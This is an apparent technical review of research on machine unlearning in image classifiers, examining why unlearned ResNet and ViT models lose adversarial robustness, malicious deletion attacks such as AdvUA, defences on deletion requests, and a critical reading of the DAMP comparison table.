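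Fine-tuning is an exception because it kept the gap even though its adversarial accuracy was low. The low accuracy surprised Tran and Woo, who conclude that the two measures "lack perfect consistency" but are correlated.

The ViT evidence is weaker. The original ViT's gap was below 0.1, and only random relabelling and SalUn raised it substantially, to about 0.25. SalUn had the lowest adversarial accuracy, but random relabelling had the same adversarial accuracy as Boundary Shrink, which hadn't raised the gap substantially.

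Six models per network are too few to establish much. If the fairness-gap had nothing to do with robustness, three given models out of six would still be the three least robust one time in twenty. Even a real correlation would not show that the gap causes the vulnerability, because an unlearning run that moves the weights a long way could affect both. Tran and Woo suggest adding a loss term that shrinks the gap, but they did not train one network with that term and one without it and then attack both, which would properly test the second conjecture.

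### Problems with the reasoning

Class variances can differ widely even when the total variance is fixed at 1. The total is the average variance within the classes plus the variance between the class means. In the example above, with classes of equal size, the original class variances average 0.61, which leaves 0.39 for the variance between the means. After unlearning, they average about 0.67 and leave 0.33. Both layers satisfy the constraint, although the gap between class variances is almost four times as large in one as in the other.

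A large gap also doesn't require a high-variance class. Variances of 0.10 and 0.60 give the same gap of 0.50 as 0.45 and 0.95, but with the first pair the gap is large because the network has packed one class very tightly. The total variance isn't necessarily 1 either. *Batch Normalization is a Cause of Adversarial Vulnerability* (Galloway, Golubeva and colleagues, 2019) describes how batch normalisation multiplies each normalised feature by a learned scale and then adds a learned shift. The scale can give the output any variance.

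Layer normalisation, before its scale and shift, makes the average squared feature of every image equal to 1. A class's variance is then 1 minus the average squared value of its mean features, so the ViT's fairness-gap measures how much more tightly the network clusters some classes than others.

The weakest step in the argument is from variance to sensitivity. Tran and Woo measure how much the features differ between photographs of one class, whereas an attack exploits how much they change when someone slightly alters one photograph. A network's features for cats may vary widely because cats look different from one another, yet barely change when a single photograph is slightly altered. The distance to the decision boundary depends on this sensitivity and on how far apart the classes are, and the fairness-gap includes neither.

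### Editing only some layers

The fairness-gaps fluctuated mostly in the middle and last layers. Tran and Woo infer that unlearning could be confined to those layers, which would save time and memory. They write in their abstract that they "demonstrate" this, but they never unlearned a class by changing only those layers. Every method they tested could change weights throughout the network, although SalUn kept the less salient ones fixed.

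The location of the fluctuations is poor evidence for the claim. Features in a late layer depend on all the earlier weights, so a small change near the input can grow through the network and become visible only near the output. The fluctuations also occurred in the models that lost the most robustness, so one could as easily conclude that an unlearning method should not change the late layers.

Updating only part of a network can be enough to make it forget a class. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, Wang and Sundaram (2025), in *Unlearning Isn't Forgetting*, removed a class from a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 by updating just two randomly chosen layers. Accuracy was 94.4% on the kept classes, against 94.8% for retraining, and 0.3% on the forgotten class. Because they chose the layers at random, the result doesn't favour editing the middle and last layers over others. They also did not test the resulting model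 against adversarial attacks.

The nearest evidence on robustness comes from transfer learning, where a developer adapts a network trained on one data set to another. *ImageNet Pre-training also Transfers Non-Robustness* (2021) found that updating the whole network consistently gave better robustness than updating part of it. Walter, Stutz and Schiele (2022), in *On Fragile Features and Batch Normalization in Adversarial Training*, obtained some robustness on CIFAR-10 by adversarially fine-tuning only the batch normalisation layers, which are spread over the whole depth of a network. Neither result concerns unlearning, but both make it doubtful that a layer's depth alone determines whether editing it is safe.

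### Where the forgotten images go

A rival explanation, based on decision boundaries, builds on the observation behind Boundary Shrink that a retrained model assigns images of the missing class to the classes they resemble. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues found that a ResNet-18 retrained without automobiles labelled most automobile images as trucks, and that automobile and truck images merged into one cluster in the network's features.

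They turn this into a test of unlearning by training a simple classifier to tell test images of trucks from images of the other kept classes, using only the network's score for "truck". They then apply the classifier to the automobile images and measure the percentage it labels as trucks. An unlearned model should give about the same percentage as a retrained one.

| Method | Automobiles that pass for trucks (%) |
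|---|---|
| Retraining | 90.1 |
| Fine-tuning | 76.7 |
| Random relabelling | 35.2 |
| Boundary unlearning | 21.5 |
| Gradient ascent | 17.1 |
| SCRUB | 9.7 |
| SalUn | 6.5 |

Fine-tuning, random relabelling, SCRUB and SalUn rank in the same order here as they do by adversarial accuracy on Tran and Woo's ResNet50s. Boundary Shrink does not fit the pattern, because it was by far the most robust of the five approximate methods in the truck experiment. The ViT results do not fit it either, because SCRUB was the most robust method there. Given these exceptions, and because the two teams used different networks, settings and forgotten classes, the agreement is only suggestive.

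The mechanism is easiest to follow for random relabelling. Suppose that at every iteration the method gives each truck image a new label, drawn evenly from the other nine classes. No single prediction can match labels that keep changing, so the network minimises its average loss by giving each of the nine classes a probability of 1/9. Those classes are then tied, and even a tiny change to the image can decide the predicted label.

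In a retrained model, moving from a photograph of an automobile that resembles a truck towards the trucks may never cross a boundary, because the model classifies trucks as automobiles too. After random relabelling, the score for "automobile" has to fall from near certainty to a tie with other classes along the same path. The relabelled model therefore has a boundary in this direction, which may have shrunk the photograph's margin (the distance to the nearest boundary).

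Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Decoupled Distillation to Erase*, analyse the same defect in terms of the loss. If a photograph of a truck is relabelled "frog", the loss depends only on the probability of "frog", not on how the network divides the remainder. The original model may have given the photograph 90% truck, 8% automobile and 2% everything else, but nothing in the loss keeps automobile more probable than the other remaining classes. Zhou and colleagues instead set the truck probability to zero and rescale the rest, which gives 80% automobile and 20% everything else. They use this argument to explain why relabelling damages knowledge of the remaining classes, not to explain adversarial attacks.

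### From wrong labels to smaller margins

Research on label noise supports the step from wrong labels to smaller margins. In *How benign is benign overfitting?*, Sanyal, Dokania and colleagues (2020) prove that, under fairly simple conditions, a classifier that perfectly fits randomly mislabelled data must be vulnerable to attack. If the images fall into tight clusters, each belonging to one class, then with enough training data almost every cluster contains at least one mislabelled image. The classifier has learned the wrong label for that image, so an attacker can turn any other image in the cluster into it with a small change. For 100 equally common clusters and 1% wrong labels, their formula shows that about 76,000 training images are enough for every cluster to contain a mislabelled one with 95% probability.

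Their experiments are consistent with the proof. They built a data set from one handwritten 0 and one handwritten 1 by adding random noise to the pixels, then flipped some of the labels and trained a network until it fitted every label. With enough pixel noise, the error under PGD rose sharply over a range of flip rates while the error on clean test images stayed near zero. Most of the adversarial examples lay close to mislabelled training images. The network fitted the wrong labels late in training. After 20 iterations, it classified the correctly labelled images well and had far fewer adversarial examples than after 160.

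*A law of adversarial risk, interpolation, and label noise* (2022) strengthens the theorem and adds that naturally occurring label errors harm robustness less than uniformly random ones. People confuse classes that look alike, so natural errors are closer than random ones to the labels that Boundary Shrink assigns. This might be why Boundary Shrink's ResNet50 was so much more robust than the randomly relabelled one, though the two methods tied on the ViT.

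The theory applies better to sample unlearning than to the truck experiment. If the operator relabels a few random images of every class, each has correctly labelled neighbours that become easier to attack. The truck experiment unlearned a whole class, so all the relabelled images were trucks, and their neighbours were mostly other trucks. The proof also requires the network to memorise the wrong labels, which it could not do because Tran and Woo redrew them at random at every iteration.

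The boundary explanation also has difficulty accounting for the size of the loss. Automobiles make up one ninth of the kept test images. Even if the retrained ResNet50 had withstood the attack on every automobile and an unlearned one on none, automobiles would account for only 11 points of the robustness gap, and four of the five gaps were more than twice that size. The lost robustness must therefore extend to classes that look nothing like trucks. Measurements near the forgotten class can show whether the damage is worse there, but the boundary explanation does not by itself explain why frogs and horses would be affected too.

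This explanation also fits fine-tuning poorly, since fine-tuning uses no wrong labels and came closest to retraining in the automobile test. There is separate evidence that relabelling misplaces forgotten images and that fitting random labels can shrink margins, but it is conjecture that the misplacement shrank the margins in Tran and Woo's networks. One could test this by attacking models unlearned with the method of Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues, which trains the forgotten images towards the classes they resemble. Under this method, 83.6% of automobiles were classified as trucks. If misplaced images are the cause, these models should be clearly more robust than randomly relabelled ones.

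### Batch normalisation

The ResNet50 and the ViT differ in their normalisation, and batch normalisation has lowered robustness in earlier studies. Galloway and colleagues trained a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10 with and without it. Clean accuracy was about 88% either way, but accuracy under PGD was 35.7% with batch normalisation and 52.9% without. Benz, Zhang and Kweon (2020), in *Batch Normalization Increases Adversarial Vulnerability and Decreases Adversarial Transferability*, found a similar drop in robustness for a ResNet50 on CIFAR-10. Batch normalisation raised the model's clean accuracy by about three points but lowered its accuracy under PGD with a budget of 1/255 from 49.3% to 36.4%.

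Batch normalisation can't explain the robustness gap on its own, because Tran and Woo's retrained and unlearned ResNet50s have the same normalisation layers. It also doesn't readily explain why the ViT, which uses layer normalisation, lost less robustness. When Benz and colleagues used layer normalisation in a ResNet50, its accuracy under a different PGD attack was 7.2%, compared with 9.2% with batch normalisation and 29.2% with neither.

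Batch normalisation might still matter because its effect changes as training continues. Benz and colleagues distinguish robust features, which remain useful under small perturbations, from non-robust ones, which predict the label well but are easy for an attacker to reverse. They made a data set in which the two kinds of feature pointed to different classes. A network with batch normalisation relied on the robust features for the first few epochs, when its predictions agreed with them up to about 80% of the time, and then shifted largely to the non-robust ones. Without batch normalisation, the network relied on the robust features throughout. Extra epochs of unlearning could therefore push a ResNet further towards non-robust features. But fine-tuning added only 50 epochs to 400, and a gradual shift is unlikely to halve a network's adversarial accuracy in that time.

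Longer training can also have the opposite effect. Humayun, Balestriero and Baraniuk (2024), in *Deep Networks Always Grok and Here is Why*, trained a ResNet-18 without batch normalisation on CIFAR-10 and found that its accuracy under PGD began to rise after about 10,000 training steps, long after clean accuracy had levelled off. By 200,000 steps it nearly matched clean accuracy. With batch normalisation, this late gain did not occur or came much later. Tran and Woo retrained their ResNet50 for roughly 140,000 steps and their ViT for more than 500,000. The ViT has no batch normalisation, so its long training may have made it more robust without doing the same for the ResNet50. Nobody has checked this for a ViT on CIFAR-10.

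A third possibility is that unlearning distorts the averages that a batch-normalised network stores during training and uses in place of batch statistics when it classifies new images. *Towards an Adversarially Robust Normalization Approach* (2020) connects adversarial vulnerability with the estimation of these statistics. The distortion could be especially large in Boundary Shrink, which trains only on trucks, but that method produced the most robust of the unlearned ResNet50s. This result counts against the explanation unless Tran and Woo froze the stored averages.

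### Fine-tuning with nothing to forget

Fine-tuning can lower robustness even when the goal is not unlearning. In *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning*, Li, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues (2025) used seven methods to fine-tune a ViT, pretrained on 14 million ImageNet images, on five smaller data sets. They tested its robustness throughout fine-tuning with 15-step PGD attacks at a budget of 1/255. Robustness at first rose with clean accuracy, peaked within the first three epochs and then declined. On Caltech-256, a data set of everyday object images, several methods reached an adversarial accuracy of about 25% at around step 400 and fell to about 10% by the end, while clean accuracy rose to about 90%.

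*ImageNet Pre-training also Transfers Non-Robustness* compares fine-tuned networks with networks trained from scratch. On most of the data sets tested, the fine-tuned networks were more accurate but less robust. Unlearned and retrained models differ in a similar way, since an unlearned model starts from existing weights and a retrained one from random weights. They might therefore differ in robustness regardless of what the operator does with the forget set.

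In both studies, however, the network was adapting to new images and new classes. Tran and Woo's fine-tuned ResNet50, by contrast, had already been trained on every image 400 times. Li and colleagues observed the early rise and fall while the network was learning a new task, and there is no direct evidence that a network that has finished learning loses robustness in the same way.

A control experiment would separate the effect of further training from that of forgetting. It would fine-tune the original model for 50 more epochs on all ten classes, with the settings used for unlearning, and measure its adversarial accuracy before and after. If accuracy falls about as much as it did in the model fine-tuned without trucks, forgetting is not the cause. If it holds steady, removing the class caused the loss.

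A second control would avoid the change from ten classes to nine by training the retrained model for another 50 epochs on the same 45,000 images. That model was never trained on trucks, so there is nothing to unlearn. If its robust accuracy fell from 52% to about 25%, the extra training would explain the fine-tuning result without fairness gaps or misplaced trucks.

SalUn and SCRUB need separate controls because they use different losses and, in SalUn's case, a different optimiser. The SalUn control would keep the restriction to salient weights but give the trucks their correct labels. The SCRUB control would drop the term that pushes the student away from the teacher. Repeating each control with different random seeds would show how much of any difference is due to chance.

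## Deleting data from adversarially trained models

Tran and Woo tested undefended networks, but an operator who expects attacks would start from an adversarially trained model, which has more robustness to lose. Zhao, Qian and colleagues had studied such models the year before in *Rethinking Adversarial Robustness in the Context of the Right to be Forgotten*, asking whether unlearning makes them easier to fool and whether some deletions do much more harm than others.

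### Random deletions

Zhao and colleagues deleted random training images from adversarially trained SVHN and CIFAR-10 classifiers, in steps from 2% to 10% of the training data. They used a first-order unlearning method, which adjusts the weights using the gradient of the loss but ignores how that gradient changes as the weights move. They then attacked the models with FGSM, PGD and CW. The CW (Carlini and Wagner) attack searches for a small change to the image that makes a wrong class score higher than the right one.

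Adversarial accuracy fell under all three attacks, and by more on SVHN than on CIFAR-10. The conference paper gives these results only as graphs, whose axes run to about 30% for SVHN and 15% for CIFAR-10, so the largest losses were probably close to those values. The graphs plot a "drop ratio", presumably the loss as a share of the original adversarial accuracy. If so, a model that started at 50% accuracy and lost 15% would end at 42.5%.

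Randomly deleting 10% of CIFAR-10 removes 5,000 images, the same number as in the truck experiment, but leaves all ten classes in place. This makes the original and unlearned models easier to compare.

Zhao and colleagues also report that malicious deletions harmed adversarially trained models more than undefended ones. They think this is because robust training relies heavily on its training data. A simpler explanation may be that an undefended network has almost no accuracy left under PGD at 8/255, the budget they used in their main experiments, so deletions can't lower it much further.

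### Sparse neighbourhoods

Their explanation is based on how densely training images surround a test image in the network's feature space. Two images are close in this space if the last layer before the class scores gives them similar features. Where training images are dense, the network can learn a robust decision boundary from many similar examples. If unlearning removes those examples, it leaves the test image in a sparse region where the boundary is less reliable.

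Zhao and colleagues measure sparsity by finding a test image's nearest training images and combining two quantities. The first depends on the ratio of each neighbour's distance to that of the farthest neighbour, and is high when most neighbours lie near the outer edge of the group. The second is the average squared distance, which is needed because the ratios don't reflect absolute distance. For example, neighbours at distances 1, 2, 3 and 4 have the same ratios as neighbours at 2, 4, 6 and 8, but their average squared distances are 7.5 and 30.

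They applied the measure to test images that an attack could flip on an ordinary network but not on an adversarially trained one. After unlearning, the attack flipped some of these images, which were on average in sparser regions than the ones it still failed to flip, whether the measure used 50 or 200 neighbours. In a separate test, images that started in sparse regions were also easier to attack after the same number of deletions.

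This evidence is correlational. Images in sparse regions may be unusual pictures that lay close to a decision boundary from the start. Deleting an image's neighbours also makes its surroundings sparser by definition, even if the network has not changed. A better test would put similar images back and check whether the robustness returned.

The sparse-neighbourhood explanation, like the one based on decision boundaries, doesn't fit the truck experiment well, because deleting every truck removes few neighbours of frogs or horses.

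### What the theorems cover

Zhao and colleagues support their account with two theorems about Gaussian data (points scattered in a bell-shaped cloud). The first gives a lower bound on the expected number of training points within a fixed distance of a given location, and this bound shrinks in proportion to the size of the training set. That is unsurprising and doesn't depend on the Gaussian assumption, because randomly deleting a tenth of the images removes, on average, a tenth of any point's neighbours.

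The second theorem links the number of training samples to robust error, the share of points that an attacker can get the classifier to mislabel. It assumes two classes in d dimensions, each a Gaussian cloud with spread σ, centred at opposite points. The attacker may change each coordinate by up to ε. Take two training sets of sizes n₁ and n₂ that satisfy

n₁ ≥ c₂ε²√d and n₂ ≤ ε²σ²/(8 log d),

where c₂ is a constant. Then, with high probability, the classifier trained on n₁ samples has a robust error no higher than the one trained on n₂.

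The conditions require the two sets to differ greatly in size. The theorem also assumes that σ is at most c₁d^(1/4), where c₁ is another constant. Dividing the first condition by the second shows that n₁ must be at least 8(c₂/c₁²) log d times n₂. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so this factor is about 64 times c₂/c₁². Deleting 10% of the data corresponds to a factor of only 1.11, so the theorem does not cover the random-deletion experiment unless c₂/c₁² is very small. The theorem makes it plausible that robustness needs a lot of data, but it does not predict how much robustness a modest deletion will remove.

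Both theorems also compare larger and smaller training sets, rather than retrained and approximately unlearned models. They can therefore explain, at most, the loss of robustness that retraining would also cause.

### Deletions chosen to expose an image

In their main experiments, Zhao and colleagues tested an attack they devised called AdvUA (adversarial unlearning attack), in which a malicious user asks the operator to delete unaltered training images. The user chooses them to make a particular test image vulnerable, even though the original model classified it correctly under attack.

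After 100 deletions per image on CIFAR-10, the attacker could fool an adversarially trained ResNet-18 on about 88% of these previously resistant images with either FGSM or PGD. On SVHN, CW succeeded on about 90%. A hundred images are only 0.2% of the CIFAR-10 training set. Deleting 100 at random had far less effect, and deleting the training images with the most similar pixels worked only slightly better than random deletion. Zhao and colleagues conclude that some neighbours matter much more than others, depending on where they lie relative to the direction of the attack.

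The 88% success rate covers only images that had resisted the attack before the deletions, so it started at zero and is not the fall in adversarial accuracy over the whole test set. Each image also had its own set of deletions, so exposing a second image could require another hundred deletions. The result does not show how many other images became vulnerable in the process.

### Losing data and approximating its removal

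Zhao and colleagues compared unlearned models with the original, so their losses combine two costs. Write a_O, a_R and a_U for the adversarial accuracies of the original, retrained and unlearned models. Then

a_O − a_U = (a_O − a_R) + (a_R − a_U).

The first bracketed term is the robustness lost by removing data, which would occur even if the operator retrained from scratch. The second is the robustness gap, the further loss from approximating retraining. The random-deletion experiment measured only the total. If a robust SVHN classifier retrained on 90% of the data would have lost just as much robustness, then the first-order method caused no additional loss.

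There is some evidence that losing data matters. Zhao and colleagues also tried chosen deletions under SISA, which retrains the affected parts of the model, and CW succeeded on around 66% of the targeted images after 50 deletions. SISA is an exact method, so approximation error can't explain this result.

The 66% and the 88% come from different attacks and different numbers of deletions, so the difference between them does not measure the effect of approximation. Chance may also have contributed to the SISA figure. Retraining gives a network new weights, so an attack that narrowly failed on some images before retraining may succeed afterwards, even if no data was deleted. The SISA graph has no curve for random deletions, which would have shown how often this happens.

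SISA retraining is still exact under adversarial training if each network trains only against attacks on itself, because the shards remain independent. Liu, Xue and colleagues (2023), in *MUter*, argue that SISA does not suit adversarial training because its shards could no longer be updated independently. That would be true if the developer trained all the networks against attacks on their joint vote.

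More importantly, Liu and colleagues argue that approximate deletion may be especially inaccurate for robust models. In ordinary training, an image affects the weights through its own loss. Adversarial training adds an indirect effect, because the weights also determine the perturbations that the developer adds to all the other images. Removing one image therefore changes the weights, which changes the worst perturbation of each remaining image, which changes the weights again. Liu and colleagues show that existing approximate methods leave out this indirect effect, and they add a term for it to the matrix of second derivatives that their own method uses. A first-order method also leaves it out, because it uses no second derivatives. The robustness gap in the random-deletion experiment may therefore have been substantial, but measuring it would require a retrained model.

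Jasiorski, Klonowski and Woźniak (2025), in *How to Protect Models against Adversarial Unlearning?*, show how to separate the effect of losing training images from the effect of approximate unlearning, though only for clean accuracy. They randomly chose up to 30% of the training images in three data sets and removed them from the models both by retraining and by approximate unlearning. Retraining barely lowered accuracy. Fisher unlearning, which adds noise to the weights according to how strongly the predictions depend on them, reduced the accuracy of a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 from 95% to 10% when only 5% of the images were deleted. Influence unlearning, another approximate method, left accuracy at 94% with one choice of settings but only 52% with another when 10% were deleted.

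Almost all the harm in that experiment came from the approximation in unlearning, but losing the data may matter more for robustness. The CIFAR-10 network had been pretrained, so it depended less on the remaining images, and adversarial training probably needs more data than ordinary training. A robustness experiment could use the same design, deleting a random 10% of the training images, adversarially retraining one model on the rest, unlearning the same images from the original model, and attacking all three models.

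Later research on malicious deletion has mostly measured other kinds of harm, such as lower accuracy on clean images. The review *How Secure is Forgetting?* (2025) still describes the overlap between classical attacks and unlearning as largely unexplored. *AMUN* (2025) tests an unlearning method on adversarially robust models, but mainly to check whether the models still forget the deleted data.

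### Who could make such requests

In their main experiments, Zhao and colleagues assumed an attacker who knows the original model's weights and may request the deletion of any training image. The attack also worked without the weights in a further test on ImageNet, in which they used a substitute ResNet-50 to choose the deletions and make the adversarial examples, then used both against other networks. With 30 deletions, the share of images on which FGSM examples from the substitute fooled a DenseNet-121 rose from 61% to 96%. For a VGG-19, it rose from 63% to 92%. These networks were undefended, so the test does not show that the attack transfers equally well between robust models.

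Access to the right training images is a bigger obstacle. People can normally ask an operator to delete only their own data. Someone who contributed a random 1% of the training set would own, on average, one of the hundred images nearest to a given target. An attacker would need many accomplices to own most of them, or have to submit suitable images before training.

In *Flexible, Efficient, and Stable Adversarial Attacks on Machine Unlearning*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2025) describe an attack of the second kind, in which the attacker contributes specially made images to the training set and later asks for some of them to be deleted. The attacker also needs to know the model's weights. As a real example of data removal, they mention Stability AI, which let artists withdraw their work from the training data of the image generator Stable Diffusion 3.0. The artists did so before training,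 so no unlearning was required.

An attack through malicious unlearning requests might be easier in federated learning, where many participants train a shared model while each keeps its own data. A single participant may therefore control a large, coherent set of examples. Zhao and colleagues left this setting to future work, and *FedMUA* (2025) has since studied such requests there.

Zhao and colleagues studied an attacker working alone, but other users may also request deletions. Jasiorski and colleagues point out that these requests could strengthen an attack by removing still more data, or disrupt it by changing the model in a way the attacker did not expect. Nobody knows which is more common.

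The threat is mostly hypothetical for now. In *Unlearn and Burn*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024) judged the current risk from their own, more destructive attack to be low because few operators had deployed machine unlearning. An attacker using AdvUA would also have to wait for the operator to delete the data, and then submit an altered image to the resulting model. AdvUA is most worrying where a single misclassified image matters, such as in a face recogniser that controls access to a building.

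### Checks on deletion requests

An operator might want to verify that images submitted for deletion were in the training data, because an attacker can use deletion requests to damage the model. In an attack by Huang and colleagues, the attacker submits slightly altered copies of training images. Unlearning these copies with gradient ascent reduced clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 to as little as 3.6%.

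They tried six ways of detecting the altered copies. Four compared image hashes (short codes that summarise a picture), one compared features from a neural network, and one compared pixels directly. A usable check must also accept legitimate requests in which the image has changed slightly, for instance because the user saved it again as a JPEG. When the attacker made only small alterations, most of the checks did worse than guessing, because the malicious copies were closer to the stored originals than the legitimate ones were.

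Huang and colleagues then considered a stricter protocol, in which the operator unlearns the stored training image closest to the one submitted. This keeps altered images out, but an attacker can still choose which genuine images to delete. Among 3,000 random sets of ten training images, the worst raised the error on the retain set to 30.9% under gradient ascent, compared with 3.8% for a typical set. Under exact unlearning, the choice of images made only a slight difference, which grew with the size of the forget set.

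Neither membership checks nor the stricter protocol would stop AdvUA, since all its requests are for genuine training images. The survey *Threats, Attacks, and Defenses in Machine Unlearning* (2024) describes two other checks. An operator could refuse a request if the model performs very differently on the requested images than on clean data, or drop requested images whose gradients differ from those of other images in their class. Researchers designed both checks for attackers who had planted manipulated images before training, so the ordinary photographs in AdvUA's requests might well pass.

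A hundred requests to delete images that are close together in feature space could look suspicious, but a family asking to delete its holiday pictures might produce the same pattern. An operator with a legal duty to erase personal data also can't refuse just because erasure would weaken the model. Measuring adversarial accuracy before releasing the unlearned model would not reliably reveal an attack either. If only the targeted image became vulnerable, the score on a test set of 10,000 images would change by 0.01 percentage points.

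The SISA result suggests that retraining from scratch is not a complete solution. *Protecting the Undeleted in Machine Unlearning* (Cohen, Kohen and colleagues, 2026) shows a similar limitation for privacy. For certain tasks, someone who controls only a few data points can reconstruct almost the entire data set by having those points deleted, even if the operator retrains perfectly each time.

Jasiorski and colleagues propose repairing the model instead of refusing deletion requests. The operator holds some images out of the original training and, when a user deletes an image, fine-tunes the model with the most similar spare. They tested this on a CIFAR-10 network after Fisher unlearning of 25 deer images had reduced its clean accuracy to 67%. Three epochs of fine-tuning with spares raised accuracy to as much as 91.4%, slightly above the retrained model's 91.0%. Most of the gain came from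 the fine-tuning itself, since even the least successful choice of images, with or without spares, reached 90.4%.

Jasiorski and colleagues did not measure adversarial accuracy, though spare images might help most there. If Zhao and colleagues are right about sparse neighbourhoods, replacing a test image's deleted neighbours should restore its robustness, so trying the repair on adversarially trained models would also test their explanation. However, the original model can't learn from images kept as spares. Jasiorski and colleagues held back about 30% of their training data, which could harm a robust model more than the deletions themselves.

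## A comparison in which most methods stay close to retraining

In April 2026, Hatami and colleagues reported much smaller robustness gaps in class-unlearned models than those in the truck experiment. Their supplementary table compares an original model, a retrained model and eight unlearned models under FGSM and PGD. Under PGD, seven of the eight unlearned models came within about seven percentage points of the retrained model's accuracy. SalUn, which produced the most fragile ResNet50 in the truck experiment, came within three. Only gradient ascent lost most of its accuracy.

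The table is a side check on a new unlearning method, DAMP. The few sentences of commentary on it do not name the data set, the network, the forgotten class or the perturbation budget. Hatami and colleagues also left these details out of the version published in June in a workshop collection, CVF's *Machine Unlearning for Vision* (2026).

### Working out the data set and network

The data set must be CIFAR-10, which has exactly 9,000 test images left after one class is removed. All twenty accuracies on retained classes are whole multiples of 1/9,000; 80.1778%, for example, is 7,216 images out of 9,000. The other three data sets in the paper don't fit. MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, also has ten classes and 10,000 test images, but no digit has exactly 1,000 of them, while CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet have far smaller classes. The figures also seem to come from a single run, because averages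 over several runs would rarely all correspond to whole numbers of images.

The network in the attack table was probably CNN-5, a small convolutional network with five layers and batch normalisation. Hatami and colleagues also trained a ResNet-18 and a ViT on CIFAR-10, but the clean accuracies of those two are too low to match the table. After SalUn, the ResNet-18 averaged 64.0% on unaltered images of the retained classes, whereas the SalUn model in the table scored 80.2% under FGSM. The original ViT averaged 73.9% without an attack, whereas the original model in the table scored 80.9% under attack. CNN-5's clean accuracy was high enough, averaging about 90% both for the original model and after SalUn.

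The perturbation budget is unknown but was probably small. The original model kept 64.0% accuracy under PGD, while the ordinary batch-normalised ResNet50 that Benz and colleagues tested kept only 36.4% at a budget of 1/255. The only clue to the forgotten class is that the original model still recognised 68.2% of its images under PGD, slightly more than for the other classes.

### The five additional methods

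The truck experiment included only two of the eight unlearning methods in the table, random relabelling and SalUn. It did not include gradient ascent or the five methods that follow.

Logit masking leaves the model's weights unchanged. Whenever the model classifies an image, the mask sets the forgotten class's score, or logit, to minus infinity, so the model predicts the class with the highest of the remaining nine scores.

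Distillation trains a copy of the original model for ten epochs. The copy learns to reproduce the original's class probabilities on retained images and to give every class the same probability, 1/10, on forget images. This target therefore doesn't rule out the forgotten class.

The next method replaces the final layer with a randomly initialised one and fine-tunes the whole network on the retain set for ten epochs. It resembles ordinary fine-tuning, except that the network must relearn how to turn its features into class scores.

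*Fast Machine Unlearning Without Retraining Through Selective Synaptic Dampening* (Foster, Schoepf and Brintrup, 2023) introduced selective synaptic dampening, which shrinks the weights that matter much more to the forget set than to the training data as a whole. It measures a weight's importance by the average squared gradient of the log-probability the model gives the right label. If a weight's importance on the forget set, F_f, is greater than α times its importance on all the training data, F, the method multiplies the weight by λF/F_f or by 1, whichever is smaller. With λ = 1 and α below 30, a weight 30 times as important to the forget set as to all the training data shrinks to a thirtieth of its value.

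Hatami and colleagues used a slightly different formula, which divides the weight by 1 + λF_f/F, and they give the threshold α as 25. In CIFAR-10, the forgotten class makes up a tenth of the training data, so if both importances are averages over individual images, F is at least a tenth of F_f and the ratio F_f/F cannot exceed 10. No weight would then reach the threshold, yet the model did forget the class. They may have computed the gradients over whole batches, or used a lower threshold, since they mention adjusting settings for certain data sets and networks.

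DAMP (depth-aware modulation by projection) also edits the weights once, without further training. At each stage of the network it computes the mean features of every class. It then takes the forgotten class's mean, subtracts whatever part a combination of the retained classes' means can reproduce, and scales the remainder to length 1. The result is a direction q that is specific to the forgotten class. The method makes the next layer less sensitive to this direction by changing its weight matrix W to

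W′ = W(I − αQQᵀ),

where I is the identity matrix and Q has one column for each forgotten class. With a single forgotten class, Q is just q.

Suppose a stage has two features, the mean of the only retained class is (2, 0), and the mean of the forgotten class is (3, 4). Scaling the retained mean can give (3, 0), which leaves (0, 4), so q = (0, 1). If a unit in the next layer has weights W = (1, 2), the edit with α = 0.5 halves the second weight and gives W′ = (1, 1). The unit's response to the forgotten mean falls from 3 + 8 = 11 to 3 + 4 = 7, while its response to the retained mean stays at 2. With α = 1, the second weight becomes zero and the response to the forgotten mean falls to 3.

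DAMP sets α separately at each stage. It trains a simple classifier on the stage's features to distinguish forgotten from retained images. If that classifier's accuracy is a, then α at stage ℓ of L is (2a − 1) · ℓ/L. An accuracy of 75% gives α = 0.5 at the last of five stages but 0.1 at the first, where features such as edges are useful for all classes.

The projection is a plausible reason why DAMP might preserve robustness. In the example, changing the second feature by 0.3 moves the unit's response by 0.6 before the edit and by 0.3 after it. More generally, when α is between 0 and 1, the edit cannot increase the length of any unit's weight vector. It can still shrink a margin, because individual images differ from their class mean. For a retained image with features (2, 0.5), the response would fall from 3 to 2.5, which could bring the image closer to a decision boundary.

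### Accuracy under the two attacks

The table gives adversarial accuracy on the nine retained classes. The last two columns are robustness gaps, so a negative number means the model was more accurate under attack than the retrained one.

| Model | FGSM (%) | PGD (%) | Gap under FGSM (points) | Gap under PGD (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 80.2 | 66.2 | – | – |
| Logit masking | 82.0 | 65.2 | −1.8 | 1.0 |
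| DAMP | 81.9 | 65.1 | −1.8 | 1.1 |
| Selective synaptic dampening | 81.5 | 64.6 | −1.4 | 1.6 |
| Original | 80.9 | 64.0 | −0.7 | 2.2 |
| Distillation | 80.3 | 63.9 | −0.1 | 2.3 |
| SalUn | 80.2 | 63.5 | 0.0 | 2.7 |
| Random relabelling | 80.1 | 61.9 | 0.1 | 4.3 |
| New final layer | 78.2 | 59.2 | 1.9 | 7.0 |
| Gradient ascent | 25.1 | 20.0 | 55.1 | 46.2 |

Under FGSM, five of the unlearned models did better than the retrained one, although SalUn's lead was a single image. Under PGD, the retrained model did best. Gaps of one or two points could easily be chance. Testing on 9,000 images leaves an uncertainty of about one point either way in each accuracy, and Hatami and colleagues used only one random seed, 42, so their results don't show how much a second retrained model would differ from the first. The 7.0-point gap for the new final layer is too large to be explained by the choice of test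 images, but another training run might still give a noticeably different figure.

Hatami and colleagues conclude that DAMP is closer to the retrained network under both attacks, while other methods "show vulnerability", but their own figures don't support this. Logit masking is slightly closer than DAMP under PGD. Under FGSM, SalUn, distillation, random relabelling and selective synaptic dampening are all closer, because DAMP overshoots the retrained model by 1.8 points. They devised DAMP and chose the settings for its competitors, so any ranking that puts it near the top would need independent confirmation.

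The distillation model had not fully unlearned the forgotten class. It still correctly classified 32.4% of that class's images under FGSM and 14.6% under PGD, while the accuracy of all the other unlearned models was at or near zero.

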